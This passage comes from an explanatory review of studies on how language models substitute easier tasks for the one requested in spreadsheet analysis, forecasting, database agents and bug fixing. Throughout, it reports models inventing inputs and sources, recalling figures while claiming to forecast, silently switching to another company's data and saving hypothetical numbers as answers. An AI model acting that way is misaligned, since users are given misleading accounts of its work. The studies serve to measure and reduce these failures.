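Rosidi then tested whether the model could catch its own mistakes. He opened a new session for each first-pass answer, pasted in the answer, attached the file and asked the model to verify every number for a presentation to executives. On the shipping file, it corrected 50 to 40 and 28 to 18. It approved the 2.6-day figure and the trend towards faster delivery, although it had just counted the 18 missing deliveries that explained the trend.

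Those approvals were right about the arithmetic. The dispatch-to-delivery average is 2.6 days, and the weekly averages fell from 3.2 to 1.0. But Rosidi had asked the model to verify numbers, which doesn't establish whether they answer the question. The same kind of review would probably pass the furniture company's formula, because its coefficients match the data. To detect task substitution, a reviewer needs the original request and an instruction to compare the answer with it.

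The review of the Olympic answer did not even check the numbers correctly. Without running any code, the model claimed that athletes without medals averaged 175.5 cm, a figure that no consistent grouping of the file produces, and concluded that taller athletes did seem to win more medals.

Rosidi claims in his article's title that ChatGPT made the same mistakes every time, but Luna avoided the mistake about the trend, and he does not report how many runs he made. The files come from interview questions on StrataScratch, a site he founded for job candidates, so they may contain more traps than an ordinary company spreadsheet. His test shows how these errors happen in a recent model, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

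### What a single transcript can prove

Smith has published hundreds of examples of chatbot mistakes. In Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026), he says he means them to demonstrate that the models are inherently unreliable, not as "gotchas". A genuine transcript proves that a model gave a particular reply at least once. If it includes the code, a reader can also see how the model reached the answer, as with the dates that Terra subtracted. But chatbot replies are normally partly random, so another user with the same prompt may get a different answer.

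In October 2025, for Mind Matters' *Large Language Models*, Smith gave five models two of his student exercises, twice each, in a new chat every time. In the first, a children's baseball league changes from six teams in each of its upper and lower divisions to seven upper and five lower. The average quality falls in both divisions because the players who move up were above average in the lower one and are below average in the upper one. The second exercise is about a machine that pays out $1 a year for ten years. An investment column had valued it at $3.52, as if the whole $10 came at the end, so the correct answer is that the machine is worth more.

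| Model | Baseball question, first and second try | Dollar-machine question, first and second try |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | wrong, right | wrong, wrong |
| Sonnet 4.5 | wrong, right | right, right |
| Gemini 2.5 | right, right | wrong, right |
| Copilot | wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong |
| DeepSeek | right, right | right, wrong |

Ten of the 20 answers were right. Four of the five models contradicted themselves on one of the questions. Copilot was consistent, but all its answers were wrong. Smith would have reported four right answers out of ten if he had run only the first round, and six if he had run only the second.

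Smith concludes that the models are inconsistent because they are unintelligent. Whatever the reason, one wrong answer is weak evidence of how often a model will be wrong. Even two in a row are weak evidence, since a model that is right three times out of four will get both of two tries wrong one time in 16. In *Illusions*, Smith gave GPT-5 the same prompt six times, asking it to explain a joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. It got the joke wrong five times. That is too often to be an occasional slip, but with only six tries the true error rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

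A correct answer can also mislead, because the reasoning or inputs behind it may be wrong. Smith gave Sonnet 4.5 credit for its second answer on baseball, although the model had argued that the promoted players were among the weakest in the lower division. Similarly, a chatbot could give the furniture company a sales figure that turns out to be close but is based on an advertising budget the chatbot made up.

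Published transcripts are also a poor sample of the responses users get. Smith looks for failures, and the Tesla newsletter presented an apparent success. Few people would post an exchange in which a chatbot asked for next year's advertising budget. So we can't estimate how common substituted forecasts are by counting the published cases, and the lack of a solid case doesn't show that they are rare.

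Transcripts also go out of date quickly. Gelman (2026), in *Retroactively Validated Hype*, discusses several of Smith's examples and points out that developers often fix within a year the failures that critics report. In one example, a user described to OpenAI's o1 model a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. Only the names of the pieces change, but o1 praised the game's new complexity. One reader of Gelman's blog reported that a later OpenAI model immediately recognized that the game was unchanged. Another found that the fast version of Google's Gemini 3 failed, while the slower "thinking" version corrected the mistake on a second try. That reader added that the puzzle was by then on the internet, where the models could have found the solution. A repeat of the oil and bond test would have the same problem, and because Smith didn't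 record the model version, nobody could tell how much had changed.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 specialized AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. So Smith's 2025 transcript doesn't show that current models can't forecast. But a question such as whether the Democrats will win the next election already specifies the event to predict. The model has to work out much more from the furniture manager's request, which also comes with a spreadsheet full of columns that are easy to run a regression on.

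## Forecasting studies: recall, extrapolation and stale answers in place of forecasts

Economists have collected many thousands of forecasts from language models and compared them with official figures. Samples this large remove the main weakness of single transcripts, but a large error still doesn't show that a model did the wrong task, because a forecast can be very wrong and still be a forecast. Evidence of task substitution has to show that the answer came from something other than forecasting. One test is to change a detail that should not affect a forecast and see whether the answer changes.

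The strongest evidence of this kind concerns forecasts of past events. If a researcher in 2025 asks a model to forecast inflation for 2015, the model may recall the figure instead of forecasting it.

### Remembering the outcome

A forecaster can run an out-of-sample test on past data by fitting an ordinary formula to figures up to 2010 and checking its prediction for 2011. A finished language model cannot be limited to 2010 data in this way. Its training text runs up to a fixed date, the training cutoff, and it may have memorized figures published before then. Researchers therefore often tell the model to pretend that it is 2010 and to ignore anything later.

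Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, first measured how well a model recalls data it would have to ignore to make a real forecast. They asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for economic figures, giving it only the name and date of each. For the US unemployment rate, its average error was 0.03 percentage points over the 405 months before the cutoff and 0.26 points over the 17 months after it. For the daily close of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the average error rose from 0.6% before the cutoff to 16.9% after it.

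In another version, GPT-4o received the index's two previous closing values. Its average error after the cutoff then fell to 0.64%, nearly as low as the 0.50% before it. The naive forecast also gives a small error, because the index usually moves by less than about 1% a day, so the improvement does not show that GPT-4o had learned to forecast. Recall was evident only in the direction of the daily change, which GPT-4o got right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

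GPT-4o's answers for dates after the cutoff also resemble invented inputs. The model gave an unemployment rate for all 17 months, although its training data contained none of those rates, and an S&P 500 value for 292 of 354 trading days. The prompt asked for a precise answer and a confidence rating, which encouraged the model to produce a number.

The researchers then tested the instruction to ignore later data. They told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. The result depended on whether they put the instruction in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions, in the user's message, or in both.

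| Location of the instruction | Answers for 2011–2023 | Refusals | Average error of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 50 | 1 | 0.05 points |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 0.61 points |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 0.59 points |

No forecaster could predict growth to within 0.05 percentage points for more than twelve years. GPT-4o's error was smaller for the years it was supposed to ignore than for 1990 to 2010, when it was 0.11 points. In the first row, then, the model almost certainly recalled the published figures and gave them as predictions, which is task substitution with recall as the proxy task.

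The results in the other two rows are not as bad as the paper's abstract suggests when it says that such instructions fail. When the instruction appeared in the user's message, GPT-4o mostly refused, which the user can at least see. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even the larger errors prove little about whether the model obeyed, because a poor answer could come from a model that really set aside what it knew or from one that imitated an ignorant forecaster. They prove that nobody can work out from such answers what the model would have predicted if its training had stopped in 2010.

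Hiding names and dates is another common precaution. The researchers removed names, numbers and dates from the opening statement of an earnings call, in which a company discusses its results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It named the right company for every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but for only 31% of calls by small firms. Masking worked better on single headlines. GPT-4o named the right firm for 7.5% of headlines about the largest firms, barely more than the 7.0% it would have got by always guessing the firm with the most headlines.

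A private furniture company's sales are unlikely to be in any training data, so its manager has little reason to worry that a model will recall them instead of forecasting. Recall matters more when judging the model's record. A chatbot that appears to have forecast the last ten years of inflation correctly may have recalled the published figures, and may not be able to forecast next year's.

### Traces of the future

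Recall can also affect an answer without supplying all of it. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet by asking each question ten times and averaging the replies. Its recalled figures for US unemployment in the 2010s were typically off by only 0.07 percentage points. Its figures for economic growth were typically off by 1.07 points and missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings.

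Part of the problem was that governments revise growth figures after first publishing them. When the researchers asked for the revised figure, the answers behaved like a blend of about 59% revised and 41% first-published growth. When they asked for the first-published figure, the revised one still had about a third of the weight. A forecaster working at the time could not have known the revised figures.

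They also tested whether the model's memory of one quarter included information from the next. They asked for growth in a given quarter and told the model to use nothing later. Then they calculated a surprise for the following quarter:

surprise = actual growth − growth that professional forecasters had expected

A model that follows the instruction has no information about this surprise, so its errors should be unrelated to it. But from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, the model's estimate for the current quarter was about 0.16 points higher when the next quarter's growth beat expectations by one point, holding current growth, recent growth and the professionals' forecast fixed.

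This test has the advantage of not treating accuracy as evidence that the model used later information. A very accurate forecast might come from skill, but skill is an unlikely explanation for errors that track an event nobody expected. However, the result disappeared when the researchers removed the adjustments, and also in the full sample from 1960 to 2024, and they call it preliminary evidence. It would show that later information contaminated the estimates, not that the model replaced the whole task with recall.

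Crane and colleagues asked the model to forecast one quarter ahead for 1995 to 2019, and its errors were similar to those of professional forecasters and often smaller. They do not treat this as a measure of forecasting skill because the model showed signs of recall.

### The same economy under a false date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) looks for recall by giving models two nearly identical prompts with different dates. One was dated May 15, 2005 and supplied the true figures for that time: an interest rate of 3.0%, economic growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The other presented the same figures as current on February 15, 2030. Both asked for the interest rate a year later and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures in the prompt.

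A model that follows that instruction should produce the same range of forecasts for both prompts, because the numbers and the permitted information are the same and both dates lie well beyond the period it may use. If the forecasts differ, the model is probably using training data about the real 2005.

This comparison covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with three variables and 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

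In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation was 3.7% and the interest rate was 1%. With the real date, the models usually treated these numbers as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. With the date changed to 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress of the preceding years, although the instruction ruled out anything after November 2005. DeepSeek's forecasts shifted in the same direction, but its explanations didn't always refer to real events, so the explanations alone would have given little reason for suspicion.

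A real forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about the financial stress, so the models that used it broke the user's rule about permitted data without necessarily recalling the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev found few replies that referred directly to events after the forecast date. One came from a second version of the test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

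A model could also fail the test because its output depends on dates in some irrelevant way. The researchers checked this by varying the false date up to 2035 and found mostly small differences, though Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season. A model might also wrongly treat "today" as the end of the permitted period, since the two normally coincide. The test is therefore good evidence that these models did not follow part of the specification, but weaker evidence that they replaced forecasting with recall.

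### Inflation in real time

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, separates forecasting from memory by testing a model on inflation figures that did not exist yet, so it could not recall them. Every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, which had no internet access, for US inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. Later they sent it the same prompt with dates from 2019 to April 2024, as other researchers do when they simulate past forecasts.

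They compared its estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which publishes daily estimates of inflation before the official figure appears. The table shows the ratio of the two average squared errors and how often each source got the direction of the monthly change wrong.

| Period | Squared error, ChatGPT ÷ Cleveland Fed | ChatGPT's wrong directions | Cleveland Fed's wrong directions |
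|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, simulated | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, simulated | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, real time | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The researchers took April 2023 as the training cutoff, though OpenAI has also given December 2023. ChatGPT's relative performance fell sharply in the second row, where the forecasts were still simulated but the training data no longer contained the answers. The last two rows cover only about a year each, so the exact ratios are uncertain. In real-time forecasts, ChatGPT's typical error was about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the Cleveland Fed.

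When the prompt was dated May 2021, 17.5% of the simulated forecasts put inflation a year later at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%. Some of the replies were therefore probably remembered numbers rather than forecasts.

The real-time forecasts had the opposite problem and hardly responded to news. The twelve-month paths all started at about the same level and ran almost parallel, whatever inflation had done since the previous forecast. Steady forecasts can be sensible when inflation is stable, but these were steady because the model had no recent news. The Cleveland Fed had more than a year of data that GPT-4 Turbo lacked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model would have reasoned with the same information.

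These answers were still forecasts, though stale, and the misleading descriptions that came with them were a more serious fault. The first reply included a claim that its figures were based on economic data available up to May 13, 2024, and a list of sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The model could not have consulted any data from that spring. The prompt included a request for sources, which made such a list likely, and Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources cited and the forecasts. A user who trusted the list would have mistaken an old guess for an up-to-date estimate.

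Newer models with web search do much better. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four of them for hourly estimates of sixteen US economic indicators before their official releases between December 2025 and May 2026. GPT-5 tied with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists, which is hard to beat.

To score each model, the researchers took the gap between its estimate and the consensus for each release, worked out how far a surprise of that size would normally move US share prices, and compared this with the actual move. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 equals the consensus. GPT-5 scored 0.004, and the other three models scored below zero. A model could score 0 by copying the consensus, but three separate checks found no sign of copying.

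All four models were still weak on consumer-price inflation, where the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat them in simulated bets. But their forecasts were no longer stale. On April 8, 2026, GPT-5's estimate for March inflation rose from about 2.7% to about 3% within hours. That day, an official report showed an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation.

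Search may not fully explain the improvement. When Alam and colleagues pasted the top ten Bing results into GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, its forecasts moved more but did not reliably become more accurate. Zhao and colleagues used newer models and a much fuller specification. It fixed the unit, the exact version of each indicator, and whether to report a monthly or yearly change, none of which the furniture company's manager supplied.

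Results also depended on how the model was set up. In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 with a plain prompt, while a team of agents built on the same model, with a separate researcher and verifier, scored 0.020. The plain prompt's estimates strayed too far from the consensus, and in the right direction only 38% of the time. The team's estimates strayed less, and in the right direction 54% of the time. Two months is a short test, but the plain prompt's failure looks like ordinary bad forecasting. Together with the strong results of specialized forecasting systems by November 2026, this is good evidence that models can do the requested task when the request defines it and the information is available.

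### Last week's winners

A model may also answer a forecasting request by assuming that the most recent results will continue. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, using data from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by their returns over the coming week. They had GPT-4o rank the stocks in 1,283 of these contests, giving it twelve weeks of returns for each stock but no company names.

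The latest week had more than ten times as much influence on GPT-4o's forecasts as the week before it, compared with about three times for human contestants. A regression of GPT-4o's predicted ranking on past rankings had an R-squared of 0.84, with most of the weight on the latest week. Sorting the stocks by the latest week alone would therefore have produced much the same list. Stocks that had done well tended to do slightly worse afterwards, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked highest were more likely to underperform.

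Repeating the latest return extends the trend in the price, unlike the naive forecast, which repeats the latest price and so implies a return of zero.

Memory does not explain the result, because the pattern was almost the same in contests the researchers built from returns after GPT-4o's training data ended. It also persisted when they described the same numbers as changes in company cash flow, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a purely statistical method would also ignore the label. A simulation provides stronger evidence. GPT-4o still expected recent movements to continue when it was given artificial returns in which a rise tended to lead to a fall.

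GPT-4o returned only a ranking and a confidence score, which is not enough to tell whether it was forecasting or just sorting the stocks by past performance. Someone who sincerely believed that winning stocks keep winning would produce the same ranking, so the safest reading is that GPT-4o made a forecast with a bad rule. Warnings about bias and requests for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the pattern. The best prompt, which had GPT-4o first reflect on research about investors who make this mistake, weakened it by about 30%.

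Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns in each of 500 cases drawn from 1926 to 2023. They asked it to forecast the next month's return and to give a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The ranges were too narrow and contained the outcome only 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the supplied returns would have contained it 78% of the time. GPT-4o particularly underestimated large gains, since 19% of outcomes were above its range and 11% were below. Yet its average forecast was too optimistic, at 2.0% a month, when the actual returns averaged 1.12%.

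GPT-4o also gave higher forecasts when it saw a chart of returns than when it saw a chart of prices, although both showed the same history. Asking for a future price rather than a future return made little difference. The sensitivity to the type of chart is a flaw in the forecasts, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o mistook one target for the other.

Even so, language models can find relationships in numbers. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could do regression from examples in the prompt, without further training. The models saw pairs of inputs and outputs, then predicted the output for a new input. They often matched standard statistical methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, and models are much more capable now. But the researchers always supplied the new input, which the furniture manager's file lacks.

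### Four chatbots pick Spanish shares

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a study from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. A higher score meant the chatbot predicted that the share would do better than the market over the following month.

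They compared three ways of prompting the chatbots. In the simple prompt, they requested a score and left the method to the chatbot. In the structured prompt, they listed twelve measures, such as the ratio of share price to earnings, with a weight for each. In the third, which they call "chain-of-thought", a person reviewed the structured answer and had the chatbot correct its mistakes over several rounds. That term usually refers to a model's own step-by-step reasoning, so the name is misleading about how much help the chatbots received.

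For each set of scores, the researchers simulated a portfolio that bet on the five highest-scoring shares and against the five lowest.

| Way of asking | Average monthly return above the index | Shares with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35 points | 55% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24 points | 58% |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04 points | 57% |

The return for the simple prompt was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other returns were high, but they come from ten months in one market, and the share of correctly predicted directions barely changed. Human reviewers sometimes kept making corrections after the first trading day, when the simulated portfolio had already started. They used only information from before the cutoff, according to the study, but they could have seen the first price movements while they worked.

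The structured prompt also changed the task to calculating a weighted scorecard, with weights the researchers had chosen in advance. A chatbot that filled in the scorecard did what the user asked, even if the score was a poor forecast. With the simple prompt, the chatbot had to decide how to turn a question about next month's returns into a calculation, much as it would with the furniture manager's question.

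The catalogue of errors is more direct evidence of substitution than the returns are. One chatbot answer used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. Another replaced missing earnings with zero and continued the calculation. A third turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a price-to-earnings ratio of 22. All three numbers are invented inputs if the reply presents them as real.

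In other cases, chatbots replaced the calculation itself. One gave every bank a score of 0.85 without assessing them separately. Another did the full calculation for some companies and a simplified one for others, which made their scores impossible to compare. The user had asked for an assessment of each company, so these are small examples of task substitution within a forecasting request. There were also plain mistakes, such as a weighted total of 0.71 that should have been 0.56.

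Asking for a correction did not always help. In one case, a chatbot acknowledged that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong, then kept using it. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend that users ask for the source of every number and check it independently, because a chatbot can invent the source as well. They found fewer errors in newer versions of the chatbots, though the same kinds of failure still occurred in January 2026. They published no error rates because they considered these too dependent on the prompt and the model.

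## Controlled tests: does the stated task govern what the model does?

Experimenters can test whether a model is doing the requested task by changing or removing the task and keeping the rest of the input the same. If the output hardly changes, something other than the task determined it. None of the tests below involves forecasting, so readers have to judge whether each result would hold for a manager who wants a forecast from a spreadsheet.

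### Sheep, goats and kiwis

This kind of test is older than language models. IREM de Grenoble's *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) describes how a team at a French institute for mathematics teaching gave 97 pupils in the second and third years of primary school this problem: a boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats; how old is the captain? The team had assumed that children check whether the data fit the question, and one member wanted to test this. Of the 97 pupils, 76 worked out an age from the two numbers.

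English speakers know another version of the problem. Kaplinsky (2013), in *How Old Is The Shepherd?*, told 32 American eighth graders (about 13 years old) that a flock has 125 sheep and 5 dogs, and asked how old the shepherd is. About three in four gave a number. According to Kaplinsky, an essay had reported the same share twenty years earlier.

The children had some excuse for adding the numbers, because school problems nearly always have an answer that uses the numbers in the text. A child may know that sheep don't determine anyone's age and still add them up because a teacher is waiting. The furniture company manager's question also differs from the Grenoble teacher's because it has an answer, and the unneeded columns are only a distraction.

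A 2024 test of language models is closer to that situation. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues took school arithmetic problems and added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. They called this set GSM-NoOp. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, but those models are two years old, and models have improved so much at arithmetic since then that the figure is no guide to current ones. Later evidence of the same weakness comes from agents that work with databases.

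### A column that the question did not need

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) examined 900 runs by three models: IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model did each of ten office tasks 30 times, with different names and data every time and extended reasoning switched off.

In one task, the agent receives a database and a question such as "What is the total revenue from Beauty products sold to customers in the North region?" It lists the tables and finds six, three of which (companies, employees and suppliers) are irrelevant to the question. The products table gives each product's category and base price, and the customers table gives each customer's region. The orders table connects the two and gives the value of each order in a column called ORDER_AMT. The agent should join these three tables, keep the orders for Beauty products from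 North customers, and add up ORDER_AMT.

DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied ORDER_AMT by BASE_PRICE before summing in 10 of its 30 runs, and the other two models made the same mistake in some of theirs. This counts a $20,000 order for a product with a base price of $150 as $3 million. The query runs without an error, and the agent saves one normal-looking number under the requested name.

Roig attributes this to a habit of treating all supplied data as relevant, and compares it to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. But the agent may simply have misread the header "amount". The word can mean a number of units, and this orders table has no quantity column, so price times amount is a natural formula for revenue. In a similar task whose orders table did have a quantity column, Roig reports a related error, quantity times base price, in only one run. Amounts in this benchmark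 typically run to tens of thousands, so an agent that looked at the values should still have doubted that they were units. If the agent did misread the header, as with "adv" in the furniture file, the error had little to do with the column being irrelevant.

Another task asked for six figures, some about a named company that was sometimes missing from the database. In those cases DeepSeek V3.1 searched for the company and found it missing, but in some runs it then used data from a company with a similar name, or dropped the condition and counted every company. The agent often mentioned the change in its reasoning, but the file it delivered contained only numbers. This is task substitution and a silent failure, because a reader of the file would mistake one company's orders for another's.

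The benchmark's answer for a missing company was 0. That is debatable, since 0 suggests a customer who bought nothing, and the request included no instructions for this case. Roig added two sentences to the request, telling the agent to start with the database's structure and to answer 0 if the company was absent. DeepSeek V3.1's success rate rose from 53% to 88%, with 240 runs of each version. Much of the failure therefore came from the missing instructions.

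Granite 4 Small failed a clearly worded task in all 30 runs. It was asked to count the customers in a file and calculate their average age to full precision, and it failed because it read through the table and estimated the figures instead of running code. On a related task, it gave a total of 305,460 when the correct total was 920,968. Llama 4 Maverick usually ran code for the customer file, but in one run where it couldn't get the code to work, it saved an answer of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5, figures it had just introduced as a hypothetical example.

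These controlled tests are the most similar to the furniture file, because the agents received tables with named columns and a business question about them. But every question was about data that already existed. Roig gives counts for only some of the errors, and a few of those errors are reasonable interpretations of vague wording, such as counting Northeast and Southeast as part of "East". All three models are at least a year old.

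### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" at 400 points partway through recorded sessions. The sessions came from three text-only simulations: ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores, ScienceWorld, where it does school experiments, and WebShop, where it buys things online. The model still saw the earlier actions, the current situation and its usual operating instructions, and it could take an action or ask the user a question. Five models responded ten times at each point, and the table shows how often they acted.

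| Model | Household chores | School experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81% | 37% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73% | 42% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 92% | 92% |

Models acted most readily when the next step was obvious. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In the household simulation, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses at points like this, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. The gap was much smaller in the online shop, where the rates were 100% and 89%.

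Not all of these actions were mistakes. Opening a safe could help with many chores, and the earlier steps gave some idea of what the user wanted. A purchase is harder to defend. In one session, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey on a product page for curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, then bought the curtains, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 shopping actions and took an action that depended on them every time, at least as judged by another model, GPT-5.4.

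In the curtain purchase, Qwen3.5-Plus treated its own earlier click as evidence of what the user wanted. Similarly, an agent that enters an invented figure of 100 for next year's advertising could treat it as the company's actual budget a few steps later.

Real users don't send "xxxx" as a task, so Liu and colleagues also ran complete sessions with tasks that were only vague or contradictory. The agent would receive the full task if it asked a relevant question, but it asked nothing in 82% of 2,250 sessions. The drop in success depended on what was missing. In the household simulation, a typical edit shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", which is still easy to understand. GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question there, and its success rate fell only from 95% to 90%. In the school experiments, some edits removed the rule for which box to choose for each result, and its success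 rate fell from 84% to 52%. It asked no question in 59 of the 62 sessions that it completed with the full task but failed with the vague one.

The manager's request has gaps of both kinds. A model that takes "next year" to mean the calendar year will usually be right, but one that needs next year's advertising budget has no way to determine it, like the agent with two boxes and no rule.

### How training weakens the task's influence

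Liu and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers often train agents to predict each step in recordings of successful sessions. If the next step is a purchase, a model can predict it by checking the product against the user's request, or by detecting that every option on the page already has a selection, which usually precedes a purchase. Training rewards both methods equally, but only the check against the request still works when the request changes.

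To look for this, they trained seven open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and tracked their attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) when it produces the next one. For each simulation, they measured attention on the same 500 prompts and responses throughout training, so any change had to come from the model. Averaged over the whole network, attention to the words of the task fell during training, while attention to the current situation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation, most individual attention units gave the task less weight than before.

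Attention is indirect evidence, because the model can get information about the task from later tokens instead. Changing the task is a better test. Liu and colleagues kept the recorded situation but substituted a task for which the recorded next step was wrong. For example, if the recorded step was to click blue and the shopper now wants red, a model that still clicks blue is responding to the situation rather than the request. In the household simulation, Ministral-8B took the unsuitable step in 6% of its responses before training and 55% after. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 0.6% to 14%. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations.

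Errors still increased when every example used to train Qwen3-8B began by restating the task. In one response, the model correctly repeated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

They then added a penalty to the training, which they call Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. Negative log-likelihood measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. It is zero if the model was certain of every token and grows as the text becomes less expected. For each recorded response, they calculate it once with the true task and once with a similar but different task, and take the ratio:

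r = L(other task) / L(true task)

Here L is the average negative log-likelihood per token, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A ratio well above 1 means that the model expects this response much more for the true task than for the other one. A ratio of 1 means that the task makes no difference. If r₀ is the ratio before training, the quantity that training tries to minimize is

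loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × average of max(0, log r₀ − log r)

The penalty applies only when the ratio r falls below its starting value, r₀. Suppose that before training L is 0.5 for the true task and 1.0 for the other task, so r₀ is 2. Training lowers them to 0.10 and 0.12. The model now predicts the response much better, but r is only 1.2, so it would give nearly the same response to the wrong task. The penalty for this example is 0.3 × (log 2 − log 1.2), or about 0.15.

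On task types absent from training, the penalty raised the average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The penalty helped only when the other task resembled the true one. With randomly chosen tasks, the results were close to those of ordinary training, possibly because a model is already unlikely to confuse tasks as different as putting a kettle on a shelf and putting a phone in a safe. For a forecasting agent, a useful pair might be "What will our sales be next year?" and "What explains our sales?", each given with the same spreadsheet.

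The penalty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. In the online shop, Qwen3-4B took the unsuitable step in 10% of responses before training, 35% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 28% after reinforcement learning with the penalty.

These experiments are good evidence that narrow training can weaken a task's influence on small models, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which developers train on a much wider range of work. More varied training may reduce the effect. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three simulations together, the rate of unsuitable steps in household chores rose to 7%, an increase about half as large as with household training alone. If, in a chatbot's training data, most spreadsheets with several numeric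 columns came with a regression, the chatbot could learn to run one whatever the user asked, but nobody has tested this.

### The same wrong answer five times

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gives a reason not to trust an answer just because a model repeats it. Four models each made five separate attempts to fix each of 50 real bugs in Python software. On each attempt, the model could submit a fix or give up. A fix counted as working if it then passed the project's tests.

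| Model | Attempts with a submitted fix | Attempts that passed the tests | Bugs with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures and measures their share of all failed attempts. GPT-5 failed 139 of its 250 attempts, and 95 of those (68%) were on 19 bugs for which it submitted a fix all five times but never a correct one. The share was 80% for Llama 4 Maverick, 40% for Claude and 16% for Gemini, which more often submitted nothing.

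Repeating a task exposes mistakes that vary between attempts. If GPT-5 had the same 44% chance of success on every attempt at every bug, it would fail five times in a row on about 5% of bugs, or roughly three of the 50. It actually failed all five attempts on 19 bugs. A user who compared the five attempts at any of those bugs would have found five confident submissions, and a majority vote could only have chosen a wrong one.

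One of the bugs was in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. Claude interpreted the task as adding a warning about a future change while keeping the current behaviour. In each of five attempts, it spent 30 to 50 steps on this and submitted a fix that failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps.

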